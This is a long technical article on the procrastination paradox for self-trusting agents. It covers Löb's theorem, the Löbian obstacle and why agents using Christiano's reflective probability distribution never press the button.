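# Procrastination in agents that trust their successors by probability rather than proof

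## The button problem and the move from proof to probability

The procrastination paradox is a problem in the mathematical theory of agents that can rewrite themselves or hand their work on to successors. An agent that trusts its successors can leave a task to them. If every successor has the same trust and reasons the same way, each one leaves the task to the next, and nobody ever does it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, wrote up the paradox in 2013 while studying how a self-improving program could justify its next version. Their agents trusted a successor only on the basis of a formal proof. Other proposals from the same circle replace proof with probability, which raises the question of whether the paradox then goes away.

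In the button problem, agents 0, 1, 2 and so on act one after another without end. Their only goal is for one of them to press a button at least once, no matter when. On its turn, each agent either presses the button or leaves it to later agents. Let L(n) be the sentence "some agent after agent n presses the button". If nobody has pressed it by agent n's turn, waiting is harmless if L(n) is true but makes the goal fail if L(n) is false. Agent 0 should simply press the button, but it is hard to write rules of reasoning that let agents trust their successors in general and still get this case right.

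### Trust by proof

*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* defines a formal theory as a set of sentences closed under logical consequence. In practice, one writes down axioms and takes everything that follows from them. The sentences that follow are the theory's theorems, and the theory refutes a sentence when it proves the sentence's negation. Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers with addition and multiplication, proves 2 + 2 = 4 and refutes 2 + 2 = 5. A sentence is decidable if the theory either proves or refutes it. "Agent 12 presses the button" is decidable if agent 12 is a program that always halts, because one can run the program, and the record of the run amounts to a proof.

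*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives the clearest version of the paradox. The paper describes an agent with a safe default action and a clever but not fully trusted component that may suggest a different action. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a valid proof, in a fixed theory T, that the suggested action does at least as well as the default. In the button problem, the default is to press and the suggestion is to wait. Pressing has value 1 and waiting has the value of the next agent's choice, so agent n waits only if it has a proof of L(n).

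Suppose T also contains a principle of trust in its own proofs: for every sentence φ, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". This seems harmless, since anyone who reasons in T presumably believes its theorems. Agent 0 can now argue as follows.

1. Agent 1's source code shows that agent 1 either presses or holds a T-proof of L(1).
2. If agent 1 presses, then some agent after agent 0 presses, and L(0) is true.
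3. If agent 1 holds a T-proof of L(1), then by the principle of trust L(1) is true. Any agent that comes after agent 1 also comes after agent 0, so L(0) is true again.
4. Either way L(0) holds. The argument is itself a T-proof of L(0), so agent 0 may wait.

Agent 1 can make the same argument about agent 2, agent 2 about agent 3, and so on. T proves L(0), L(1), L(2) and so on. Each agent's decision to wait looks like sensible delegation, but because every agent waits, all of these theorems are false. Fallenstein and Soares stress that the informal reasoning requires only enough trust in the successor's reasoning and does not depend on any detail of how the agent works, so replacing proof with another form of trust does not obviously help.

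### Löb's theorem and the price of avoiding the paradox

Logicians could have predicted trouble from the principle of trust alone. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if what it proves about the whole numbers is true. Consistency is much weaker than soundness. Suppose Peano arithmetic is consistent, and add the false axiom "Peano arithmetic proves 0 = 1". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no sufficiently strong consistent theory proves its own consistency, so the new axiom leads to no contradiction. The enlarged theory is therefore consistent, even though it proves falsehoods.

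When φ is 0 = 1, the principle of trust means T proves that if it proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1, and so T proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T is therefore inconsistent. Löb's theorem (1955) is more precise. It states that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" for some particular φ, then T already proves φ.

The proof relies on the diagonal lemma. For any property of sentences that T can express, there is a sentence G such that T proves "G holds exactly if G has that property". If the property is "T does not prove it", G means "T does not prove this sentence", which is the sentence Gödel used. The proof of Löb's theorem uses the lemma to get a sentence K such that T proves K ↔ (□K → φ), where □φ means "T proves φ", and the rest takes a few lines.

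1. T proves K → (□K → φ), one half of the definition of K.
2. T can reason about how proofs combine, so from line 1 it proves □K → (□□K → □φ).
3. T proves □K → □□K, because a proof of K is a finite object that T can check.
4. Lines 2 and 3 together give □K → □φ.
5. If T also proves □φ → φ, it proves □K → φ. By the definition of K, that makes K a theorem.
6. Since T proves K, it proves □K, and with line 5 it proves φ.

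With L(0) as φ, Löb's theorem implies that if T trusts its own proofs of L(0), then L(0) is a theorem of T, whatever code the later agents run. In Fallenstein and Soares's set-up, by the same theorem, an agent with such a theory can even prove that its own default action is the worst one available.

The obvious way to avoid the paradox is to let T be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which mathematicians generally assume to be consistent. ZFC does not contain the principle of trust, so step 3 of agent 0's argument fails. Agent 0 has no proof of L(0), so it takes its default action and presses the button. But the agent now cannot approve any successor that also reasons in ZFC, however harmless the change. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares treat the two problems together, since the obstacle is how ZFC avoids the paradox, and a good solution to the obstacle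 must not bring the paradox back. They find the same obstacle in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement.

An agent can gain some trust in its successors by using a stack of theories. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus an axiom that Tₙ is trustworthy. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven steps, the agent uses T₀ and cannot approve any successor on these grounds. In the button problem, that agent presses the button, so the seven before it were right to wait. But an agent that can rewrite itself only seven times is a poor model of one that improves itself indefinitely.

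### Why an endless chain of trust goes wrong

L(n) is an existential sentence, meaning it claims that some number has a property that can be checked for each number. If such a sentence is true, a theory can prove it by exhibiting a case. For example, if agent 40 presses, the record of its run proves L(0). If such a sentence is false, there may be no refutation. If no agent ever presses, arithmetic proves for each agent that it does not press, but no finite number of these facts refutes L(0), and there may be no other proof that does.

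A theory can therefore consistently contain L(0) together with "agent k does not press" for every ordinary number k. The models of such a theory, meaning the structures in which its axioms hold, contain nonstandard numbers. The ordinary numbers are the intended model of Peano arithmetic, but not the only one. Suppose we add a new name c to Peano arithmetic, with the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. A contradiction would use only finitely many of these axioms, and some large ordinary number satisfies any finite set of them, so the extended theory is consistent. Gödel's completeness theorem says that every consistent theory has a model, so there is a structure that obeys all the axioms of arithmetic and contains an element c larger than every ordinary number. In the models of the theory with L(0), some agent does press the button, but its number is nonstandard, so it comes after every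 actual agent.

*The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that bears on replacing the stack of seven theories with an infinite sequence, one for each agent. If each theory in such a sequence extends Peano arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models, so none is sound, though they may be consistent.

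The button shows why, at least for a sequence of theories that a program can write out. Suppose agent n uses the theory Tₙ and waits if it finds a Tₙ-proof of L(n). The four-step argument still works, except that in step 3 agent n trusts the next theory instead of its own. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because no theory trusts itself. Every agent still finds its proof and waits, so each Tₙ proves something false about the ordinary numbers. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists Yudkowsky's note among the write-ups of a workshop held that December, next to one in which Fallenstein built an infinite sequence of theories that does stay sound. As Fallenstein and Soares describe the result, each theory trusts the next only for claims of the form "for every time t, such-and-such holds at t", where one can check each single case. Their example is "up to time t, the AI does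 not destroy the world". An agent in this sequence can trust all its successors never to do a certain kind of harm. This trust does not cover L(n), which has the form "there is a time at which such-and-such holds".

### Why probability looked promising

Löb's theorem is about proof, which is all or nothing, but mathematicians also hold opinions about statements they haven't proved. Fallenstein (2013), in *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, gives the example of the twin prime conjecture. Nobody has proved it, but each new pair of twin primes larger than all the known ones should very slightly raise one's probability that it is true. If an agent could assign probabilities to sentences about its successors, it might trust them with 99.9 per cent confidence without needing the principle that Löb's theorem forbids.

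A short argument shows that the obstacle does fall away. Take the sentence 0 = 1 again, and suppose that a system gives it probability 0 and knows its own probabilities well enough to be certain that this one is below 0.1. The system is then certain of the sentence "if my probability for 0 = 1 is at least 0.9, then 0 = 1", because the condition is false. If a probabilistic Löb's theorem held, this certainty would force the system to accept 0 = 1, but the probability stays at 0. A theory that reasons by proof cannot do the same, because it would have to prove that it never proves 0 = 1, which Gödel's theorem rules out for any consistent theory. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem does not bind probabilistic reasoners, and adds that he did not use it to obtain a positive result. The observation removes an objection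 to self-trust but leaves open whether the trust would be well placed.

By then a candidate system existed in theory. In March 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász circulated a proof that a probability distribution over sentences can describe its own values to any finite precision. Tarski had shown in 1936 that no sufficiently strong consistent theory can define truth for its own sentences, and MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the new result a "loophole" in that theorem.

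Such a distribution should at least respect logic. The essay *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* calls a distribution coherent if it gives probability 1 to every theorem of the background theory and 0 to every sentence the theory refutes, and satisfies P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ) for all φ and ψ. The probabilities of mutually exclusive sentences therefore add. If agent 1 has probability 0.5 of being the first after agent 0 to press, and agent 2 has probability 0.3, then L(0) must have probability at least 0.8.

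Another essay, *Is logic epistemically appropriate?*, recalls that no computable distribution can be coherent with first-order logic. A program that computed such probabilities, even approximately, could separate the theorems of arithmetic from the sentences arithmetic refutes, and no program can do that. Christiano's distribution is therefore an ideal that no machine could compute. Logical inductors, which came later, are computable but reach coherence only in the limit.

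### The threshold rule

An agent needs a rule for acting on its probabilities. Suppose the agents get a payoff of 1 if anyone ever presses the button and 0 if nobody does, and pressing now reduces agent n's payoff by a small amount ε, called its tolerance. If agent n presses, it gets 1 − ε for certain. If it waits, it gets 1 with probability P(L(n)) and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is P(L(n)). Agent n therefore presses only if P(L(n)) is below 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, an agent presses if it gives L(n) probability 0.98 and waits if it gives L(n) probability 0.995.

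The model includes a cost of pressing because an agent certain of L(n) would otherwise be indifferent, and its choice would depend on how it breaks ties. Fallenstein and Soares's proof-based agent waits when there is a tie, because it requires only that waiting do at least as well as pressing. Agent n counts only its own cost. If it also counted a later agent's cost, waiting would be worth (1 − ε) × P(L(n)). This never exceeds 1 − ε, the value of pressing, so no agent would have a reason to wait.

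Coherence does not make this rule safe. Confidence in L(0) is justified if the first agent after agent 0 to press is agent 1 with probability 1/2, agent 2 with probability 1/4, agent 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. The probability that some agent up to agent k presses is then 0.5 for k = 1, 0.75 for k = 2 and 0.875 for k = 3, and it approaches 1 as k grows, which supports a probability of 1 for L(0). Suppose instead that the agents are programs that never press, and that the background theory proves this of each agent separately but cannot refute L(0). The probability that some agent up to agent k presses is then 0 for every k. Coherence still permits a probability of 0.995 for L(0), all of it resting on models in which an agent with a nonstandard number presses, so with ε = 0.01, agent 0 waits.

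Countable additivity excludes the second distribution. It requires the probability that some number has property F to be at most the limit, as k grows, of the probability that some number up to k has F. The limit here is 0, so L(0) would have to get probability 0, and agent 0 would press.

For any system that trusts by probability, we can ask whether it can falsely believe that a later agent will press, and whether it acts on that belief for ever. Unfounded confidence alone does little damage. If agents 0 to 39 all give their sentences an unfounded 0.995 and agent 40 gives L(40) only 0.6, agent 40 presses, the goal is met, and the earlier forty were right. The harm comes when L(n) is false and agent n has left the button alone. Then no agent after agent n presses, and under the threshold rule this means that every one of them gave probability 1 − ε or more to its own false sentence. The self-trusting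 proof theory has both faults. ZFC, if it is sound, never proves a false L(n), but an agent that relies on it cannot trust a successor that reasons the same way. Critics object that real chains of agents end, and a deadline or a discount on late pressing does change the calculation. But even the endless version is a fair test of any system said to get round Löb's theorem. Fallenstein and Soares reported in 2014 that Christiano's probabilities run into the paradox "in almost the same form" as proofs do.

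## A probability distribution that describes itself

Tarski's theorem has a short proof. Suppose a consistent theory defined a predicate True and proved, for every sentence φ, that φ is true if and only if φ. The diagonal lemma gives a liar sentence, and the theory proves that this sentence holds if and only if it is not true. The theory therefore proves that the liar sentence is true if and only if it is not true, which makes the theory inconsistent.

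Most logicians respond by describing a language's truth in a richer language, whose truth must be described in a still richer one. Others keep a single language and let the liar sentence be neither true nor false. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász objected to this second response in the passage of their 2013 draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, that MIRI published with its announcement. They wrote that such a language cannot test whether a sentence is undefined, and that many harmless self-referential sentences become undefined along with the paradoxes. They proposed to give up the truth predicate and let the language describe a probability instead.

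### The reflection principle

The construction starts with a theory T, such as Peano arithmetic or ZFC, and adds to its language a symbol Pr that assigns a number to each sentence (strictly, to the sentence's code number). P is still the actual distribution, which lies outside the theory and gives a probability to every sentence, including those that contain Pr. The aim is for Pr to describe P.

Coherence alone does not achieve this. T has no axioms about Pr, so a coherent distribution can give φ probability 1 and also give probability 1 to the sentence "Pr(φ) = 0". The reflection principle supplies the missing link. For every sentence φ of the larger language and all rational numbers a and b:

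> if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

For example, if P(φ) is 0.7, then P gives probability 1 to "0.69 < Pr(φ) < 0.71" and to "0.6999 < Pr(φ) < 0.7001", but the principle does not require it to give any particular probability to "Pr(φ) = 0.7". The bounds may lie outside the range 0 to 1, so the principle also applies to a sentence with probability 0, which falls between −1 and 0.001.

Conversely, if P gives positive probability to "a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b", then P(φ) lies between a and b, inclusive. If P(φ) were below a, the principle would give probability 1 to "−1 < Pr(φ) < a", and coherence would then require P to give probability 0 to "a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b". The same argument rules out a value above b. So P gives probability 0 to any description of itself that is wrong by a measurable amount.

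### Why the bounds must be strict

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that T proves equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1/2". Since P respects T's theorems, P must assign both sentences the same probability.

Suppose P(G) = 0.4. This lies between −1 and 1/2, so by the reflection principle P gives probability 1 to "Pr(G) < 1/2". That sentence is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out every value below 1/2. Now suppose P(G) = 0.6. This lies between 1/2 and 2, so P gives probability 1 to "Pr(G) > 1/2", which makes G false. Then P(G) = 0, which again contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out every value above 1/2.

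Only P(G) = 1/2 is left, and it is possible because the principle's bounds are strict. With a = 0.49 and b = 0.51, P must assign probability 1 to Pr(G) lying between them, and likewise for any narrower interval around 1/2. But no such interval determines which side of 1/2 Pr(G) is on. If the principle allowed a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b, one could take a = b = 1/2. P would then assign probability 1 to Pr(G) being exactly 1/2, which would make G false and force P(G) to be 0, so no value of P(G) would be consistent.

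Exact self-knowledge can make other systems inconsistent too. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) starts from a small set of axioms for probability and adds the rule "if φ has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that φ has probability 1". The resulting theory is inconsistent. Let λ be a sentence equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1", and suppose λ had probability 1. By the added rule, "λ has probability 1" would also have probability 1. That sentence implies that λ is false, so λ and its negation would both have probability 1, which is impossible. Hence λ does not have probability 1. But this is equivalent to λ, so the theory has proved λ. Its axioms give probability 1 to whatever it proves, so λ also has probability 1, which is a contradiction. Christiano's principle doesn't yield the added rule, because from P(φ) = 1 it gives certainty only about sentences such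 as "Pr(φ) > 0.999".

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (Yudkowsky, 2013), the post that announced the result, uses the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." By the same calculation, the statement's probability is exactly 0.3. Yudkowsky describes the resulting attitude as a 30 per cent chance that the probability is a tiny bit under 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance that it is a tiny bit over. If someone asks whether the probability is over 0.2999, the answer is a definite yes.

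These differences are infinitesimal, meaning smaller than 1/n for every positive integer n, and P can be certain of something false as long as the error is that small. Let H be a sentence equivalent to "Pr(H) = 0". If P(H) were greater than 1/n for some n, P would be certain that Pr(H) > 1/n. This contradicts H, so P(H) would be 0, which is impossible if it is greater than 1/n. P(H) is therefore 0, and P gives probability 1 to the negation of H, "Pr(H) is not 0", even though that is false. For each n, P is also certain that Pr(H) is within 1/n of 0.

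In the models that satisfy all these certainties, then, Pr(H) is a nonzero infinitesimal. ZFC proves that for any positive number, some whole number exceeds its reciprocal. For Pr(H), that whole number must be larger than every ordinary one. A reader of the announcement worked out that the construction produces only nonstandard models in this sense, and the draft's authors agreed. So the system necessarily includes the nonstandard numbers that could make a false L(n) look true.

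The principle sometimes permits more than one value for a sentence's probability. Let W be equivalent to "Pr(W) > 1/2", so that W asserts its own high probability, whereas G denied its own. Then P(W) = 1 is stable, because P assigns probability 1 to "Pr(W) > 1/2" and therefore to W. P(W) = 0 is also stable, and the principle permits P(W) = 1/2 as well. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* reaches the same three candidates and finds no obvious way to narrow them down.

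### Why such a distribution exists

P cannot be defined by giving probability 1 to every theorem, 0 to every sentence that T refutes and 0.5 to the rest. A commenter on the announcement proposed this, and another replied with a counterexample from set theory. ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, decides none of the sentences "the axiom of choice is false", "the axiom of choice is true and the continuum hypothesis is false", and "both are true", so each would get 0.5. These sentences exclude one another, so their probabilities should add up to at most 1, but they would add up to 1.5.

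The proof that a suitable P exists does not construct one. It shows that some distribution belongs to the set of distributions that describe it correctly.

The construction begins with the set A of all coherent distributions over the larger language. A coherent distribution P amounts to a way of randomly drawing a complete theory, one that settles every sentence. The procedure goes through a list of all the sentences. Whenever the choices so far leave a sentence φ open, it adds φ with the probability that P gives it conditional on those choices, and otherwise adds its negation. The finished theory contains φ with probability P(φ). *Logical Induction* (2016) uses the same link between coherent probabilities and complete theories, and credits it to Gaifman (1964).

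The fixed-point theorem needs three facts about A.

1. A is not empty. T is consistent, so it has a model. Give Pr any values there, and let a distribution assign 1 to the sentences true in the model and 0 to the others.
2. A is convex, which means that an average of two coherent distributions, with any weights, is coherent. The conditions for coherence are linear equations, so averaging preserves them.
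3. A is compact. For distributions, this means that any infinite sequence has a subsequence whose values converge for every sentence, and that the limit is again in A. To find the subsequence, pick one along which the values for the first sentence converge, then thin it out so that the values for the second sentence converge too, and so on down the list. The diagonal of this process, which takes the first term from the first subsequence, the second from the second and so on, converges for every sentence. The limit is coherent because each condition involves only a few values at a time.

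For each P in A, the sentences "a < Pr(φ) < b" for which a < P(φ) < b is true together describe P to any finite precision. The map f sends P to the set f(P) of all distributions Q in A that give probability 1 to every one of these sentences. Q must describe P correctly but need not resemble it. The reflection principle holds for P exactly when P is in f(P).

The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees such a P if each f(P) is nonempty and convex and the map f has a closed graph. (Kakutani's original theorem covers finite-dimensional spaces only. A reader noticed this and pointed the authors to the versions by Fan and Glicksberg.)

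f(P) is nonempty because any finite part of the description of P leaves room to give Pr suitable rational values, so it cannot contradict T. By the compactness argument that produced nonstandard numbers, some model of T satisfies the whole description at once, and the sentences true in that model define a Q in f(P). f(P) is convex because if two distributions both give a sentence probability 1, so does any average of them.

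Suppose distributions P₁, P₂, … converge to P, distributions Q₁, Q₂, … converge to Q, and each Qₖ is in f(Pₖ). The graph of f is closed if this always implies that Q is in f(P). To check that it is closed, suppose a < P(φ) < b. Since Pₖ(φ) converges to P(φ), it also lies strictly between a and b for all large k. For those k, Qₖ gives probability 1 to "a < Pr(φ) < b", so the limit Q does too.

This step needs strict bounds. With non-strict bounds, a and b could both be 1/2. If Pₖ(φ) = 1/2 + 1/k, then Pₖ(φ) converges to 1/2 but never equals it, so no Qₖ would have to give the sentence a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b probability 1, and the limit might not either.

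The sentence G illustrates the theorem. If P(G) is below 1/2, every Q in f(P) has Q(G) = 1, and if P(G) is above 1/2, every Q in f(P) has Q(G) = 0. On a graph of Q(G) against P(G), this is a line at height 1 that drops to 0 at P(G) = 1/2. A fixed point must lie on the diagonal Q(G) = P(G), which neither piece of the line meets. But when P(G) is exactly 1/2, the description of P doesn't settle whether Pr(G) is slightly below or slightly above 1/2, so Q(G) can take any value from 0 to 1. These values form a vertical segment that crosses the diagonal at 1/2. The theorem guarantees such a crossing for all sentences simultaneously.

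One reader noticed that an early draft stated the theorem only for sentences φ that do not contain Pr. That version would be trivial, since a distribution whose only values are 0 and 1 could satisfy it. The proof already covered sentences that contain Pr, such as G, and the authors corrected the statement. Another reader pointed out that the axioms of T cannot mention Pr. Induction in arithmetic is an infinite family of axioms, one for each formula, and reasoning by induction about agents that consult Pr requires the axioms for formulas that contain Pr. The reader proposed allowing any T that is consistent with the description of every coherent distribution, and argued that ZFC with Pr in its axioms qualifies. Christiano replied that this looked right.

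### What the proof does not supply

The proof gives no way to find P, and no program could compute P anyway, because P is coherent. The proof also does not single out one P, as the sentence W suggests.

*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* later recovered a weaker result by constructing a distribution that a program can approximate in the limit. For each sentence, the program produces an endless series of estimates that settles on the right probability, though nobody can tell from the series when it has settled. The construction also replaces the bare symbol Pr with an explicit definition.

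No probability distribution definable in arithmetic can give probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. A definition of such a distribution would also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) applies this argument to probabilities that range only over models with the ordinary numbers. The limit-computable distribution is definable in arithmetic, so it must give some true sentences of arithmetic a probability below 1.

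### What the authors hoped for

Christiano brought the idea to a MIRI workshop, and Yudkowsky recalls that the group spent a week proving that one version after another could not work or would not help with self-modification. A version that looked as if it might work came a day after the workshop was due to end. Christiano presented the result at Harvard in October 2013 (MIRI, *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth*, 2013).

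The hope was that an agent could build a successor that trusts as much mathematics as the agent does. In the discussion of the announcement, Christiano said he wanted a formal system able to express thoughts like "Everything I think is pretty likely to be true". The converse of the reflection principle partly achieves this. Suppose an agent and its successor both use P, and the successor acts only if its probability for "this action is safe" is at least 0.99. If the agent gives any positive probability to the claim that this condition holds, then P already gives "this action is safe" a probability of at least 0.99. This is also the agent's own probability, so neither has to use a weaker theory than the other.

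*Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* examines why this trust does not let Löb's proof establish every sentence. Let θ be any sentence, and let S be equivalent to "if Pr(S) > 0, then Pr(θ) = 1". Suppose P(S) > 0. By reflection, P assigns probability 1 to "Pr(S) > 0", so it assigns positive probability to S and "Pr(S) > 0" together, and therefore to "Pr(θ) = 1". By the converse, P(θ) = 1. We have now shown that if P(S) > 0, then P(θ) = 1, which is what S says about Pr. In Löb's proof, S would follow from this, and then θ. But if θ is 0 = 1, then P(θ) = 0, so P(S) must also be 0. S is then true of P only because P(S) is exactly 0, and P cannot assign probability 1 to that exact value, just as it could not for H.

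The trust has a gap at the same places. P(G) is 1/2, but an agent that learned "Pr(G) ≥ 1/2" should assign G probability 0, because that statement is the negation of G. The same looseness also affects decisions.

One reader sketched an example with a sentence F equivalent to "Pr(F) < 0.1", so that P(F) = 0.1. The agent can choose A, which pays 10 if F is false and nothing if F is true, or B, which always pays 5. A pays 9 on average. But suppose P assigns probability 1 to the agent choosing B, and the agent values each option by its expected payoff conditional on choosing it. The principle does not constrain probabilities conditional on an event of probability 0. P can therefore assign probability 1 to the claim that, under Pr, F has a probability above 0.5 conditional on the agent choosing A. This is possible because Pr can give that choice an infinitesimal probability. The agent then values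 A at less than 5 and chooses B, in agreement with P. Another reader had run into similar problems and concluded that the principle was too weak for this kind of agent.

Yudkowsky said in the announcement that the Löbian obstacle was not yet resolved. Resolving it would take a version of the theory that a computer could specify and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it. An extension to set theory was at an even earlier stage, and he warned that it might not work out. Another difficulty was that P satisfies every instance of the reflection principle but gives probability 0 to the general sentence "the reflection principle holds".

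## Why agents using that distribution never press the button

Agents that use Christiano's distribution get the button problem wrong, and *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reports that his logic fails the paradox. The problem is a small example of reflective reasoning, and MIRI announced Christiano's construction as what seemed to be the first definition of truth expressive enough for such reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, write that many of the obstacles Gödel's theorem creates for proof-based agents carry over to early probabilistic logics "in a straightforward way". They cite Fallenstein's MIRI working paper from the same year, *Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic*.

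The agent never presses the button, whichever coherent reflective distribution P it uses. The 2013 theorem of Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász guarantees that such a distribution exists but leaves open which one. The derivation below applies to all of them because it uses only coherence, the reflection principle and the diagonal lemma.

### The button as a claim about Pr

All the agents use the same reflective distribution P and follow the threshold rule with tolerance ε. P can assign probabilities to their actions only if its language can express this rule. So let Press(n) be equivalent to "Pr(L(n)) < 1 − ε", where L(n) is the sentence "there is a k > n such that Press(k)".

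These definitions are circular, because Press(n) mentions L(n), which contains Press. The diagonal lemma, which produced the sentence G, also has a version for formulas with a variable. This version resolves the circularity by supplying a formula Press(x) for which T proves the equivalence for every n. T needs no axioms about Pr for this, so the existence theorem still applies.

With ε = 0.01, Press(5) means that Pr(L(5)) is below 0.99, and L(0) means that at least one value in the infinite sequence Pr(L(1)), Pr(L(2)), Pr(L(3)), … is below 0.99. Every claim about the agents is therefore a claim about the distribution they share. The agents' behavior depends on the actual values P(L(n)).

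*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* points out that the proof for Christiano's logic defines L(n), the statement that some agent after n presses, directly rather than recursively. A recursive definition would say that L(n) holds if agent n + 1 presses or L(n + 1) holds. Every L(n) could then be true even if no agent ever pressed, because each L(n) would hold whenever L(n + 1) did. The direct definition rules this out among the ordinary natural numbers, because a true L(n) requires some particular agent that presses. This makes procrastination harder to sustain, but agents using the reflective distribution still procrastinate.

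### The derivation

Suppose that some agent n has enough doubt to press.

1. By assumption, P(L(n)) < 1 − ε.
2. Any agent that comes after agent n + 1 also comes after agent n, so T proves "if L(n + 1), then L(n)". By coherence, P(L(n + 1)) is at most P(L(n)), so it is below 1 − ε too.
3. The reflection principle, with bounds −1 and 1 − ε, says that P gives probability 1 to "−1 < Pr(L(n + 1)) < 1 − ε". (If ε is irrational, any rational number between P(L(n + 1)) and 1 − ε will do as the upper bound.) That sentence implies Press(n + 1), so P(Press(n + 1)) = 1.
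4. Agent n + 1 comes after agent n, so T proves "if Press(n + 1), then L(n)". By coherence, P(L(n)) = 1.
5. This contradicts line 1.

So P(L(n)) is at least 1 − ε for every n. Since an agent presses only when its probability is below 1 − ε, no agent ever presses, and every L(n) is false.

Suppose that ε = 0.01, P(L(0)) = 0.98 and P(L(1)) = 0.95. Agent 0 would press, as we want, because 0.98 is below 1 − ε = 0.99. But by the reflection principle, P assigns probability 1 to Pr(L(1)) being below 0.99, and therefore to agent 1 pressing. P(L(0)) must then be 1, which contradicts the assumed 0.98. The same problem arises if P(L(0)) = 0. P(L(1)) would also be 0, so P would again assign probability 1 to agent 1 pressing, and P(L(0)) would have to be 1.

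If an agent doubts that any later agent will press the button, it must expect the next agent to be at least as doubtful, because "someone after agent 1 presses" is a stronger claim than "someone after agent 0 presses". A doubtful agent presses, so the first agent can be sure that the next one will press, and it no longer has any doubt. Waiting would be right if the successor had any real doubt, but the same reasoning applies to the successor, so it has no doubt either and waits too.

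Coherence alone allowed L(0) to have probability 0 as well as an unfounded 0.995. Reflection, which was supposed to let agents trust one another, rules out 0 and forces each agent to assign a probability of at least 0.99 to a false sentence.

A larger tolerance doesn't help. With ε = 0.3, the derivation shows that every P(L(n)) is at least 0.7, and again nobody presses. The failure occurs even with ε = 0, where pressing carries no penalty and an agent waits only if it is certain that a later agent will press. If P(L(n)) were below 1, then by reflection P would assign probability 1 to Pr(L(n + 1)) being below 1, and therefore to agent n + 1 pressing. P(L(n)) would then be 1, which is a contradiction. So every agent is certain that a later one will press. The penalty for pressing is in the model for convenience and has little to do with the failure.

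Step 3 of the derivation requires agent n + 1 to use the same distribution as agent n, because the reflection principle covers only P's beliefs about P itself. Step 3 also requires T to contain the rule that agent n + 1 follows. Agents that trust their successors because they reason alike meet both conditions, and researchers wanted the distribution for such agents.

### Where the false belief sits

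P assigns L(0) a probability of at least 0.99, but L(0) is false. It is less obvious which part of P's description of the agents is wrong. The values P(L(0)), P(L(1)), P(L(2)), … never increase and never fall below 1 − ε, so either they all stay strictly above 1 − ε or they all equal 1 − ε from some agent onwards.

Suppose ε = 0.01 and every P(L(k)) is strictly above 0.99. Reflection, with bounds 0.99 and 2, gives probability 1 to "0.99 < Pr(L(k)) < 2", so Press(k) has probability 0 for every k. P is therefore right about each agent, since none of them presses. It also gives probability 0 to at least one of the first million agents pressing, because a million zeros add up to zero. Yet it gives more than 0.99 to "some agent presses".

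This breaks countable additivity, and all of the misplaced probability is on models in which the agent that presses, c, has a nonstandard number. In such a model, c presses because Pr(L(c)) is below 0.99. The reflection principle doesn't cover L(c), because it applies only to sentences that can actually be written down, and a sentence about a nonstandard number can't be. The doubt that the derivation excludes for agents 0, 1, 2 and so on can therefore reappear at an agent that comes after all of them. Similarly, in the proof-based case, the infinite chain of theories in what Yudkowsky (2013) calls the Procrastination Theorem had only nonstandard models.

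Experience doesn't correct the mistake either. L(0) holds exactly if one of the first million agents after agent 0 presses or L(1,000,000) holds. P gives probability 0 to any of those million agents pressing, so P(L(0)) = P(L(1,000,000)), and agent 1,000,000 is exactly as confident as agent 0 was. Seeing in the record that all its predecessors waited doesn't change this, because P already gave probability 1 to each of them waiting, and conditioning on an event with probability 1 changes nothing.

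**An infinitesimal error about P's own values.** Suppose instead that P(L(k)) is exactly 0.99 for every k. Reflection makes P certain that Pr(L(k)) lies in every open interval around 0.99, such as (0.9899, 0.9901), but it leaves open whether Pr(L(k)) is below 0.99, and Press(k) depends on this. The same happened with the sentence G, whose probability had to equal the threshold stated in G.

P may then give a high probability to ordinary agents pressing. For example, it can give probability 0.99 to a scenario in which every Pr(L(k)) is infinitesimally below 0.99 and every agent presses, and probability 0.01 to a scenario in which every Pr(L(k)) is exactly 0.99 and nobody presses. Each L(k) then has probability 0.99, as it should. But because the actual value of P(L(k)) is 0.99, and not below it, all the agents wait. An infinitesimal error about P(L(1)) therefore leads P to give probability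 0.99 to the false claim "agent 1 presses".

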